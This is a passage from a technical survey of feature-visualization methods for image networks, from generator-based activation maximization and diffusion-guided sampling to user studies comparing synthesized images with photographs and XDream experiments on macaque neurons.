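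Comparing activations can reveal some of these gaps. If a photograph activates a unit more than the best generated picture does, either the generator can't produce what the unit responds to or the search has failed to find it. Xiao and Kreiman's search found pictures that activated most of the tested units more than any photograph did, so gaps this serious are probably uncommon with the fc6 generator. A picture that activates a unit more than every photograph can still lack something that would raise the activation further.

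## Obtaining many different pictures for one neuron

DGN-AM tends to find nearly the same picture for a neuron every time it searches. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues show this for the "cardoon" output unit (a cardoon is a thistle-like relative of the artichoke). Searches starting from different random codes all gave a close-up of one plant against a green background, with two or three flowers at slightly different angles. The nine training photographs that activate the unit most strongly look much the same, but randomly chosen cardoon photographs vary far more.

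A search for the highest activation should find an image similar to those nine photographs, but the result reveals little about the other images that the network recognizes as cardoons.

A better prior alone would not fix this, because the most probable image can be quite unlike a typical one. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the normal distribution in their 2026 study of DINOv3. Suppose a code has 4,096 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The most probable code is all zeros, but nearly every code drawn this way has a length close to 64 (the square root of 4,096), and practically none is shorter than half that. A search for the most probable point can therefore end somewhere that random draws almost never come near, even if the probability model is perfect.

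### Starting from different kinds of photograph

An early remedy was to start the search in different places. Random starting images usually lead to the same result, so *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* starts from averages of similar photographs:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a category through CaffeNet and record the 4,096 activations in layer fc7 for each one.
2. Reduce these activations to two numbers per photograph, so that similar photographs lie close together on a map.
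3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and start a search over pixels from each average.

For the "grocery store" unit, the ten searches gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For "bow tie", they gave a tie on a white background, one or two people wearing ties, and cats wearing ties. The researchers call these the unit's facets. A unit can have several facets without being polysemantic. For example, a unit that responds to both red and green peppers may still represent a single concept, peppers.

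The facets may also explain why earlier pictures looked muddled. If nothing directs a search towards either a red pepper or a green one, different areas of the image can turn into different peppers. Starting from one cluster's average makes this less likely.

The same procedure works for hidden units, using the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activate the unit most. Units in higher layers had more facets than units in lower ones. But the researchers chose the number ten themselves, and each starting image already contains the rough layout and colours of real photographs. The method can show which known kinds of photograph a unit responds to, but it is unlikely to reveal a kind that the collection lacks.

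### An update with three terms

Nguyen and colleagues took a different approach and replaced the search for a peak with sampling, which aims to produce each image as often as its probability warrants. For the output unit of category $y$, the relevant probability is $p(x|y)$. By Bayes' rule, its logarithm is again $\log p(x) + \log p(y|x)$ plus a constant, so its gradient splits into one part for the prior, $g_{\text{prior}}$, and one for the classifier, $g_{\text{unit}}$. A method called Langevin sampling follows this gradient in small steps and adds random noise each time, so that the image wanders among probable images instead of stopping at a peak. With a separate weight for each part, every step changes the image by

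$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1\, g_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon_2\, g_{\text{unit}} + \epsilon_3\, n$$

where $n$ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. The first term moves the image towards natural images of any kind. The second moves it towards images that the classifier assigns to the category, and the third makes it jump around a little.

The theory requires equal weights on the first two terms and an extra step that rejects some of the moves. Nguyen and colleagues left out the rejection step, which requires calculating $p(x)$, and set the weights separately because this worked better in practice. The pictures are therefore only approximately samples from $p(x|y)$.

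Several earlier methods correspond to particular settings of the three weights:

| Method | What the update changes | $\epsilon_1$ (natural images) | $\epsilon_2$ (the unit) | $\epsilon_3$ (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on raw pixels | Pixels | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Search with a penalty on squared pixel values | Pixels | λ | 1 | 0 |
| DGN-AM | Code | λ | 1 | 0 |
| Best version of Plug & Play Generative Networks | Code | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

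Without the first term, all images count as equally probable, and the search can end in unrecognizable noise. The squared penalty is equivalent to assuming that images follow a normal distribution centred on the average image. The gradient of its logarithm points toward that average, so each step moves the image slightly closer to it. DGN-AM applies the same penalty to the code and relies on the generator to keep the picture natural. None of these three methods adds random noise during the search, so they can produce different pictures only from different starting points, and even different starting points often lead to the same picture.

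The second term also differs from the usual objective in a way that matters for variety. It uses the logarithm of the softmax output, whose gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log s_i}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}$$

As $s_i$ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, so once the classifier is nearly certain, the second term has little effect and the other terms can keep changing the picture. The resulting collection therefore shows what the network confidently assigns to the category, including pictures whose activation is well below the maximum. In a search on the raw activation $a_i$, the corresponding term does not fade in this way.

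### Learning the first term

The first term requires the gradient of $\log p(x)$, and nobody has a formula for the probability of a natural image. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the gradient with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore data after someone has added noise to it. If $R(x)$ is the restored version of $x$ and $\sigma$ is the size of the training noise, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

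The approximation becomes exact for an ideal network as the noise shrinks to zero. Suppose the data are single numbers from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is 0.1. If the noisy value is 2, the best guess for the original is 2/1.01, or about 1.980, because values nearer zero are more common. The formula gives (1.980 − 2)/0.01, or about −2, which is the true gradient at that point. Restoring a noisy value moves it towards more probable values, so the output minus the input gives the direction in which probability increases.

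The researchers compared several ways of using this idea:

| Version | What supplies the first term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x, which changes pixels | An autoencoder for images | Increasingly blurred pictures that hardly changed in hundreds of steps |
| DGN-AM, which changes the code | Nothing in this comparison | Better pictures, but nearly the same one after many steps |
| PPGN-h, which changes the code | A separate seven-layer autoencoder for codes | Quality and variety similar to DGN-AM |
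| Joint PPGN-h | The generator and encoder together, trained with added noise | Faster change and better pictures |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | The generator and encoder together, trained without noise | The best pictures, with slightly slower change |

In the two joint versions, the generator turns a code $z$ into a picture and the encoder turns the picture back into a code, so $R(z) = E(G(z))$. This probably works better than a separate autoencoder because the code has to pass through a realistic picture. The generator still produced sensible pictures when the researchers added noise of up to 20% of the average activation to the codes of photographs. A code unlike any photograph's can therefore produce a natural-looking picture, and encoding that picture gives a more suitable code.

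The noiseless version follows the theory least closely. Its generator was never trained as a denoiser, so the formula for the gradient does not strictly apply. Noise of size 10⁻¹⁷ is also far too small to change a picture noticeably, so the variety must come mainly from the first term and the different starting points. The comparison with DGN-AM supports this, because the two methods differed only in the learned prior. But when the researchers made $\epsilon_1$ too large, the pictures changed from one generic image to another and lost their connection to the category.

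For the "volcano" unit, the method produced dormant and erupting volcanoes, with one peak or two, under midday, sunset and night skies. Nguyen and colleagues also measured quality and variety over all 1,000 ImageNet categories. A separate classifier recognized the intended category in 59.6% of the generated pictures, compared with 76.1% of real photographs. Generated pictures of the same category were still less varied than photographs, with an average similarity score of 0.23 compared with 0.10. They did not report these figures for DGN-AM, and the claim that the method produces more variety than DGN-AM rests on comparing the pictures by eye.

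The method also works for hidden units. For these units, the softmax compares a unit with the others in its layer at the same position. Earlier work had identified unit 196 of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer as a face detector. The pictures obtained for it included human and dog faces, masks, and houses with windows like eye sockets. A search for one best picture could easily have missed the houses. Confirming that the unit responds to such houses outside the generator's output would require testing it on photographs of them.

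### Searching for a prompt

A diffusion model offers a stronger prior, and a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion can make any number of pictures from one prompt by starting from different noise. Researchers can therefore search for a prompt whose pictures activate the neuron. An earlier method, DiffExplainer, adjusts the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but the result usually doesn't correspond to actual words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a prompt that people can read.

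DEXTER begins with a sentence such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___". BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills the blanks. The search changes only a list of 768 numbers, placed in front of the sentence, that influences which words BERT picks. Stable Diffusion draws the completed sentence in four denoising steps, and the picture goes to the network under study. A backward pass then computes gradients from the unit through Stable Diffusion and BERT to the 768 numbers. A choice between words has no gradient, so the program uses an approximation that treats the choice as if it were gradual.

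For one hidden unit with activation $a$, the search lowers

$$-a \;-\; \sum_i \log s_i(w_i)$$

where $s_i(w)$ is the probability BERT gives to word $w$ in blank $i$. The word $w_i$ is the one with the best record so far, judged by the average activation over all the rounds in which BERT chose it. (For an output unit, $-\log$ of its probability replaces $-a$.) The second loss is necessary because the gradient that reaches BERT through the diffusion model is very weak. It gives the search a shorter path to the 768 numbers, and the average keeps one lucky picture from establishing a poor word.

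Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER on 30 ImageNet categories and generated 100 pictures for each. In 15 categories, annotators had judged the classifier's five most important features to be incidental, such as parts of the background. In the other 15, the five features belonged to the object itself. Adding the second loss raised the average number of pictures that activated the intended category from 12 to 75 out of 100.

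Giving Stable Diffusion only the category's name scored an average of 65. Nearly all of DEXTER's advantage came from the categories with incidental features, where it scored 63 against 43 for the name alone. In the other group, DEXTER scored 88 and the name alone scored 86, a negligible difference given how much the categories varied. This makes sense because the name describes the object, and DEXTER can add the background that the classifier also relies on.

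Some of the words DEXTER finds are informative even without a picture. Waterbirds is a dataset in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. For a classifier trained on it, four runs of DEXTER gave words for the background instead of the bird: "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds. The researchers had to exclude the words from earlier runs to get four different ones, so searching for a prompt can also give repeated results.

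The team also used CLIP to score how much each method's pictures resemble a good photograph. DEXTER scored 0.94 and DGN-AM 0.74, or 0.96 and 0.57 when the score also took account of the category. Newer generators therefore draw better pictures, but these scores do not measure the unit's response. In a separate study, 100 participants compared the pictures with the image regions important to each feature. DEXTER did better on meaning and context, and DiffExplainer did better on shape, texture and colour. A method that works through words may be poorly suited to a unit that responds to a texture that has no name.

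### Guiding the diffusion model directly

Zhou and colleagues make this objection precise and offer a method without a prompt, EnergyDPS. They start from the distribution of natural images $p(x)$ and require the average activation to reach some level $m$. Many distributions meet this requirement. The one that departs least from $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is

$$q^*(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$$

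where $\beta$ is just large enough to bring the average activation up to $m$. The gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of $\log p(x)$ plus $\beta$ times the gradient of the activation. These are the first two terms of the earlier update, with the unit's raw activation in place of the classifier's log probability.

Now let $q$ be any other distribution that reaches the required activation, such as the pictures Stable Diffusion makes from some prompt. Zhou and colleagues prove that

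$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q^*\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The last term is zero only if $q$ equals $q^*$. Unless some prompt produces exactly $q^*$, using prompts takes the pictures further from natural images than necessary. The proof doesn't show how large this excess is. It could be tiny for a unit that responds to lions and large for one that responds to an unnamed curve or texture.

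EnergyDPS adds the unit's gradient to an ordinary diffusion process. At each denoising step, the program uses the predicted noise to estimate the finished image $\hat x_0$, runs the estimate through the network under study, and adds a multiple of $\partial a(\hat x_0)/\partial x_t$ to the current noisy image. This requires no extra training, so it works for any unit whose activation has a gradient. However, $\hat x_0$ is a rough estimate early in the process, when many finished images are still possible. The proof that the process samples from $q^*$ applies to an ideal version with a correction that nobody can calculate in practice.

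Adjusting $\beta$ gives pictures at different activation levels, and these pictures can show different things. For one feature, pictures with lower activation showed green surfaces with white lines, like a tennis court. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and the court became less important. The pictures with the highest activation would, on their own, have suggested that the feature was only about the ball.

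### Methods that use no generator

Other researchers have returned to hand-made priors and improved them. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues introduced MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves, from broad shading to fine detail. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its light and dark bands fall). MACO fixes the magnitudes at values suited to natural images and changes only the phases. Fine noise can't build up because the finest waves never get stronger. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO as the first method to give clear pictures for large modern networks without a learned image model. In a user study, Fel and colleagues still found a vision transformer harder to interpret than ResNet-50 or VGG-16.

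In *VITAL* (2025), Gorgun, Schiele and Fischer compare the picture's features with those of real images. VITAL matches the whole distribution of feature values, because matching only their average and spread would oversimplify real images. It sorts both sets of values and pulls each of the picture's values toward the real value of the same rank. The network under study classifies VITAL's pictures correctly more often than MACO's, and CLIP recognizes them far better than those of the other methods tested. Two user studies also found them easier to interpret, although they sometimes look like paintings. For a hidden unit, VITAL uses real images that activate it, so the result depends on which images are available, a weakness it shares with multifaceted visualization.

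Neither method can replace an object with one a generator draws more easily. But each search produces only one picture, and phases or feature values that look plausible overall can still combine into an impossible object.

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen sparse features of DINOv3, with the activations roughly matched:

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
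|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Automatic image quality (QualiCLIP) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Automatic image quality (NRQM) | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity of the common theme, average from four people (1 to 4) | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| Seconds per picture | 48 | 217 | 96 |

Raters scored clarity by looking at four pictures at a time, without knowing which method had made them. All four raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but by very different margins. One scored it 2.90 against 2.77 for MACO, and another 3.57 against 1.02. The averages in the table are calculated from the individual scores, while the paper's summary lists 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92. The raters also described EnergyDPS pictures in slightly more similar words.

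These results favour EnergyDPS, but they don't isolate the effect of removing the prompt. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, while EnergyDPS used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the same collection the researchers had used to find the features. The comparison with MACO is also uncertain, because the paper expands the acronym differently and describes a search over pixels that should remain stable under small changes, but doesn't mention fixed magnitudes. At a later layer of DINOv3, EnergyDPS and MACO had almost identical QualiCLIP scores.

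In a test on one of these features, DEXTER's best picture reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. The developers of a competing method ran the test, and it covered a single feature, but this kind of failure would be expected if their argument about prompts is correct.

Zhou and colleagues also used EnergyDPS to compare single neurons with sparse features. They made four pictures for each of 100 neurons and 100 features, and the language model GPT-5.4 scored how clearly each set showed a common theme. Only 28% of the neurons scored above 2.5 on the four-point scale, compared with 74% of the features. They attribute the difference to many neurons responding to several unrelated things, which a single clear picture of a neuron might not have revealed. The same generator made all the pictures, so it can't explain the difference on its own. However, no people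 checked the scores.

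## Generated pictures against photographs

A picture can look clear and realistic without helping anyone understand the unit it was made for. A more direct test of whether it helps is to show people pictures for a unit and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. In the main tests of this kind, photographs that strongly activate the unit helped people at least as much as synthesized images did. But the synthesized images were made without a generator, so these results don't show how generator-made pictures would compare with photographs.

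### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people can predict the activations of hidden units in GoogLeNet (Inception V1). In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that activate a unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or synthesized images. Participants also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

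The synthesized images came from the method that Olah and colleagues described in *Feature Visualization*. Like MACO, it builds an image out of waves, but it strengthens the broad waves instead of fixing all the magnitudes. This is a hand-made prior, as are the jitter, random rotations and changes of size that the program applies during the search.

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They were right in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthesized images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 64% of trials with synthesized images and 84% with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs and said much more often that they were very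 confident.

A second experiment, with 80 units, compared ten experts with 13 lay people and varied the number of reference images:

| Reference images | Accuracy with synthesized images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong | about 65% | 73% |

Experts did no better than lay people, and both groups did better with photographs. In the first experiment, participants also did better with photographs on nine units that the researchers had picked because they looked easy to interpret. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthesized images were, and a few found them exhausting to look at.

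Photographs have a built-in advantage in this task because participants also choose between two photographs. If a unit responds to dogs' snouts, its top photographs will show dogs, and a participant can pick the new photograph with a dog in it without knowing that the snout matters. Borowski and colleagues reply that the main purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural images. That is a good answer if the only goal is to predict the unit's behavior, but the task can't show whether people have understood which part of the image the unit responds to.

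The synthesized images were less useful even though they activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Stopping the search when the activation reached the level of the photographs produced images that had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Supporters of synthesized images claim that these images isolate the features that cause a unit's response from whatever usually accompanies them in photographs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which this isolation should help. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and hid part of each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square. They placed the square where it minimized the unit's activation in one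 copy and where it maximized it in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

Five groups of 50 people took a test with different reference images, or none. The group that saw synthesized images was right about 67% of the time, and the group with no reference images was right 60% of the time. The groups that saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesized images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch all scored 66% or 67%. The two researchers who led the study also took the test and did only slightly better.

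Much of this accuracy requires no knowledge of the unit, since always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would have scored 63%. The reference images therefore added little, and synthesized images added no more than photographs.

The task may be too coarse to reveal a small advantage. The researchers acknowledge that a square of fixed size can't precisely cover whatever drives a unit. Even the blurred photographs, which show directly where the important patch is, gave no extra help. Synthesized images may still contain causal information, but the study offers no evidence that people get more of it from them than from photographs.

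### Larger networks and other methods

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images and others on about one million. Larger networks might have been easier to interpret, because a network with more units can rely less on units that respond to several things.

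With photographs as references, people were right in about 80% of trials for every network, though slightly less often for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Synthesized images were less helpful than photographs for every network for which the researchers made them. They made none for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to do so. Synthesized images were also less helpful for networks with higher classification accuracy, while photographs showed no such trend.

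One of the nine networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. A search on such a network should find fewer ways to raise the activation with meaningless noise. Its synthesized images helped people significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more.

Even the 80% figure overstates how well people understand the units, because they were choosing between photographs from the two extremes of activation. Zimmermann and colleagues report that accuracy fell dramatically when they made the task harder. Most photographs activate a unit to an intermediate degree, and people learn little about those from either kind of reference image.

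The method of synthesis also matters, so a result for one method need not hold for another. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* describes a covering task with 174 participants and output units from three networks. People who saw MACO's pictures chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw pictures from Olah's method, who did not do significantly better than people who saw no pictures. Nobody saw photographs as references, so we can't tell from this study whether MACO closes the gap between generated pictures and photographs.

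### Tests with generator-made pictures

A generator could make synthesized images more useful, because people are used to looking at realistic pictures. But the images could also share a weakness of photographs. If a generated image shows a lawn mower on a lawn, a viewer can't tell whether the neuron responds to the mower or the grass. Fel and colleagues argue that a learned generator's contribution can't be separated from that of the network under study. This claim is too strong for output units, where the altered-class controls did separate the two for some properties, but it is much harder to answer for hidden units.

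Several studies have asked people to judge generator-made pictures, but the tasks differed. Gale and colleagues used Plug & Play Generative Networks to make 100 pictures for each unit in three layers of AlexNet. They showed people each unit's pictures in a ten-by-ten grid, to compare people's interpretations with direct measurements of the units' selectivity. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) cites this work among several studies in which people often struggled to make sense of synthesized images. Interpreting a picture is also different from predicting a unit's response. People might all recognize a lighthouse in the pictures for a unit that doesn't respond to most photographs of lighthouses.

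In the DEXTER user study, participants could answer that they saw no similarity between a generated picture and the important region of a photograph. They gave this answer less often for DEXTER's pictures than for DiffExplainer's. This is evidence that DEXTER's pictures resemble the right parts of photographs. The study did not test whether the pictures help people predict activations as well as photographs do.

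In another experiment, Carnemolla and colleagues compared generated pictures with photographs directly, using a language model as the viewer. They trained classifiers to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One classifier learned from photographs with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older group, and another learned from balanced photographs. DEXTER made 50 pictures for each age group. A language model that accepts images described each picture, and a second copy of the model turned the descriptions into a report on the classifier's biases. The researchers produced reports from training photographs in the same way. The two kinds of report scored 0.90 on average on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1.

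This suggests that generated pictures can partly replace unavailable training photographs. But two reports on the same subject, written to the same instructions, would probably score high anyway. The report on the younger group for the biased classifier mentions the surplus of men only as a slight tendency. It lists this after skin tone and facial features, in which the researchers had not deliberately introduced any bias.

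### Whether synthesized images and photographs take the same path

Two images can activate the same output unit through different hidden units. If a synthesized cat activates the "cat" output through hidden units that photographs of cats don't activate, it may reveal little about how the network recognizes cats in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether this happens in GoogLeNet, using Olah's method. They chose output units because the training labels define what those units should respond to.

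For each layer, they compared the activations for pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two images rank the activations from highest to lowest. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between two photographs of the same category, $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different categories, and $r_{\text{syn}}$ the average between a photograph and a synthesized image for its category. The score for the layer is

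$$\frac{r_{\text{syn}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means the synthesized cat activates the layer as a cat photograph does. A score of 0 means it resembles a cat photograph no more than a pizza photograph does. For example, if the three correlations were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.35, the score would be 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.

The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The low scores in the early layers are not surprising, since a synthesized image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. Those in the middle layers are more troubling, because Olah and colleagues had described units there as responding to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should activate the units for a cat's parts. The higher scores near the output don't prove that the network processes both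 kinds of image the same way there, because similar activations can arise in different ways.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their evidence shows that the images are unusual inputs for most of the network, but their conclusion goes somewhat further than that. Two photographs of airplanes often share a blue sky as well as wings, and the shared sky raises $r_{\text{same}}$. A synthesized airplane without a sky would score lower, even though the sky may not affect the unit. A line drawing of a cat might also score poorly, although it correctly shows what a cat looks like.

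The experiment did not use a generator. Generated pictures would probably score higher because they share more of the ordinary colours, textures and backgrounds of photographs. For the same reason, a high score would be weak evidence that such a picture explains the unit, since the generator could get it by drawing a typical scene around a small feature that alone activates the unit. Geirhos and colleagues describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. They also showed that someone who can modify a network can make its synthesized images show almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

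### What the highest and lowest points can tell

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what one could learn from a perfect search. Suppose it finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with both values. Can we then predict the activation for a new image?

If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, guessing 5 for a new image is never wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the images that produce the minimum and maximum activations can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, another possible unit has the same two images and the same two values but responds very differently to other images. Nor can any method guarantee a correct answer to the simpler question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

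The extremes of a unit's activation determine little about its response to other inputs. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and an activation that we already know is a weighted sum of them. The search finds a maximum of 1 when both inputs are 1 and a minimum of 0 when both are 0. The weights could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.1 and 0.9, so if the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the activation could be 0.9 or 0.1. With only one input, the two extremes would determine the activation for every input value, but this is one of the few cases in which they allow an exact prediction. If we know that the activation changes very slowly as the input changes, we can at least tell whether some new images will produce an activation closer to the maximum or the minimum.

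The theorems concern guarantees, and a method without a guarantee can still be useful. People who saw synthesized images in Borowski's first experiment were right 82% of the time, which would not happen if trained units behaved arbitrarily between their extremes. The theorems also don't cover methods that show more than the two extremes, such as EnergyDPS, which can generate images at several activation levels.

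The argument doesn't favour a unit's top photographs either, since nine photographs show the activation at only nine points. A large random sample of photographs can't guarantee the activation for any particular new image, but it does allow a statistical estimate of how the unit responds to photographs of the same kind. Oikarinen and colleagues relied on this when they measured how well labels fitted units across the whole ImageNet validation set.

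### Generated pictures as tests of a label

Generators can also test a label that someone has already proposed for a unit. The procedure is simple:

1. Put the label into a prompt and generate a set of pictures.
2. Collect comparison images, either from other prompts or from random photographs.
3. Run both sets through the network and compare the unit's activations.

In a search for a preferred image, the program changes the picture until the unit responds, so high activation is expected. Here the prompt depends only on the label, and the unit may fail to respond, which makes this a real test of the label. The comparison images matter as much as the images made from the label, because a unit that responds to pictures of lamps may respond just as strongly to many other things.

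The LINE method described earlier scores each proposed concept in this way, using five pictures, but it uses the scores to choose the label. With so few pictures, the chosen label may have scored highest partly by chance. A fair check of that label would need new pictures, preferably from a different generator.

Generators can supply images that collections of photographs often lack. A generator can make as many examples of a rare concept as the test requires, provided it can draw the concept. It can also separate things that usually appear together. For the "lawn mower" unit, one could generate mowers on grass, mowers on a concrete floor, and lawns without a mower. If the average activations were 20, 19 and 2, respectively, the unit would respond to the mower and hardly depend on the grass. If they were 20, 8 and 9, the grass would matter about as much as the mower.

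Such a test depends on the generator following the prompt. If nearly all the mowers in a model's training pictures were on lawns, the model may add some grass to the concrete, just as the models that Bohacek and colleagues studied added palm trees too often. A person or a segmentation network can check the pictures for grass before they are used to test the unit. It is harder to notice an unwanted texture or style of lighting that accompanies the concept in every picture.

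Carnemolla and colleagues used a test of this kind to check whether the language model in DEXTER had invented parts of its reports. They added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the prompt for the pictures. The classifier's activation rose, which indicates that the cues matter to the classifier. However, DEXTER's reports are also based on generated pictures. If the generator always draws something else along with the cue, that other thing could be responsible for both the report and the rise in activation.

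Their study also examined the five most important features for the "dog sled" category in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, and found that none included a sled. Pictures of an empty sled indoors, and of dogs in snow without a sled, could show whether the category really depends so little on the sled. Edited photographs would be a useful second check.

### Which images answer which question

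On current evidence, photographs are a better guide than generated pictures to how a unit will respond to other ordinary photographs. The photographs that activate the unit most strongly are enough to show roughly what it prefers. Measuring how often it responds to something, or misses it, requires a large random sample of photographs.

A search with a generator is better for checking whether any image outside the collection activates the unit more. Xiao and Kreiman found such images for most of the units they tested. Experiments on neurons in animals' brains use generators for the same purpose. To test whether a particular feature matters, it is better to change that feature and keep the rest of the image as constant as possible, using prompts or by editing a photograph.

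Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesized images to explore what a unit might respond to, rather than to confirm it, and always looking at photographs as well. Borowski's first experiment shows why using both can help. For one unit, only four of ten people chose correctly with synthesized images, but nine did with photographs. For another unit, it was the other way round. In the 2021 covering task, though, a mixture of both kinds gave no higher average accuracy than either kind alone, so the benefit may be limited to certain units.

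## Generated pictures shown to neurons in the brain

Nobody knows the weights of the connections in a living brain, so researchers can't calculate how changing a picture would affect one of its neurons. They have to show the picture and count the neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other cells. Estimating a gradient by testing each of the 4,096 numbers in a code separately would take more than 4,000 presentations per step. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) instead used XDream, a method with a genetic algorithm that keeps the codes that produce the strongest responses and recombines them to make new ones.

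### One round of XDream

XDream uses the same fc6 generator as most of the DGN-AM experiments. Ponce and colleagues recorded from macaque monkeys, mainly in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to complex things such as faces. Some recording sites gave the signal of one neuron, while others mixed the signals of several neighbours. One round, or generation, goes as follows:

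1. Run 40 codes through the generator to get 40 pictures. In the first generation, these are blurry grey textures.
2. Show each picture once for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100 to 200 milliseconds. The monkey earns drops of water or juice for keeping its eyes on a spot in the middle of the screen.
3. Measure the firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appears, and subtract the background rate.
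4. Keep the ten codes with the highest scores unchanged.
5. Make 30 new codes, each from two parents in the current generation. One parent contributes 75% and the other 25%.
6. Give each number in a new code a 25% chance of mutating, which adds a random amount from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.75. About 1,000 of the 4,096 numbers change each time.

Codes with higher scores are more likely to become parents. If the firing rate for picture $i$ is $z_i$ standard deviations above the average for its generation, the probability of choosing its code is

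$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/2}}$$

A picture that scores two standard deviations above average is therefore about 2.7 times as likely as an average one to be chosen as a parent. This preference is fairly mild, which limits the influence of pictures that score well by luck.

A session lasted one to three hours and ran for up to 250 generations. In every generation, the researchers also showed 40 reference images, including faces, places and line drawings, to detect changes in the neuron's general responsiveness.

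### Evolved pictures and photographs

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments in the inferior temporal cortex of six monkeys. In 45 of the experiments, the response to the evolving pictures changed significantly, with an average rise of 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. Responses to the reference images stayed roughly constant or fell slightly.

In 24 of 46 experiments, the strongest response to an evolved picture was significantly greater than the strongest response to a reference image. The reverse was true in one experiment, and the other 21 showed no clear difference. The reference images came from sets of 108 or 2,550, so a larger set might have contained a photograph that evoked a stronger response.

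The pictures generated for one neuron repeatedly showed a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller, round, pinkish region with several dark spots. Pictures from different days were similar but not identical. Of the ten natural images that activated this neuron most, five showed the head and torso of a monkey. Pictures generated for another site showed a tan area with two large black dots side by side, and those for a site that responded most strongly to photographs of places showed straight-edged shapes. Few of the pictures were lifelike, and some did not resemble any identifiable object.

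At one site, the evolved pictures somewhat resembled a person in a protective mask and gown. An animal-care worker dressed like this visited the monkeys every day, and photographs of the worker activated the site slightly more than the evolved pictures did. This suggests that the preference came from experience, although the resemblance is a matter of judgement.

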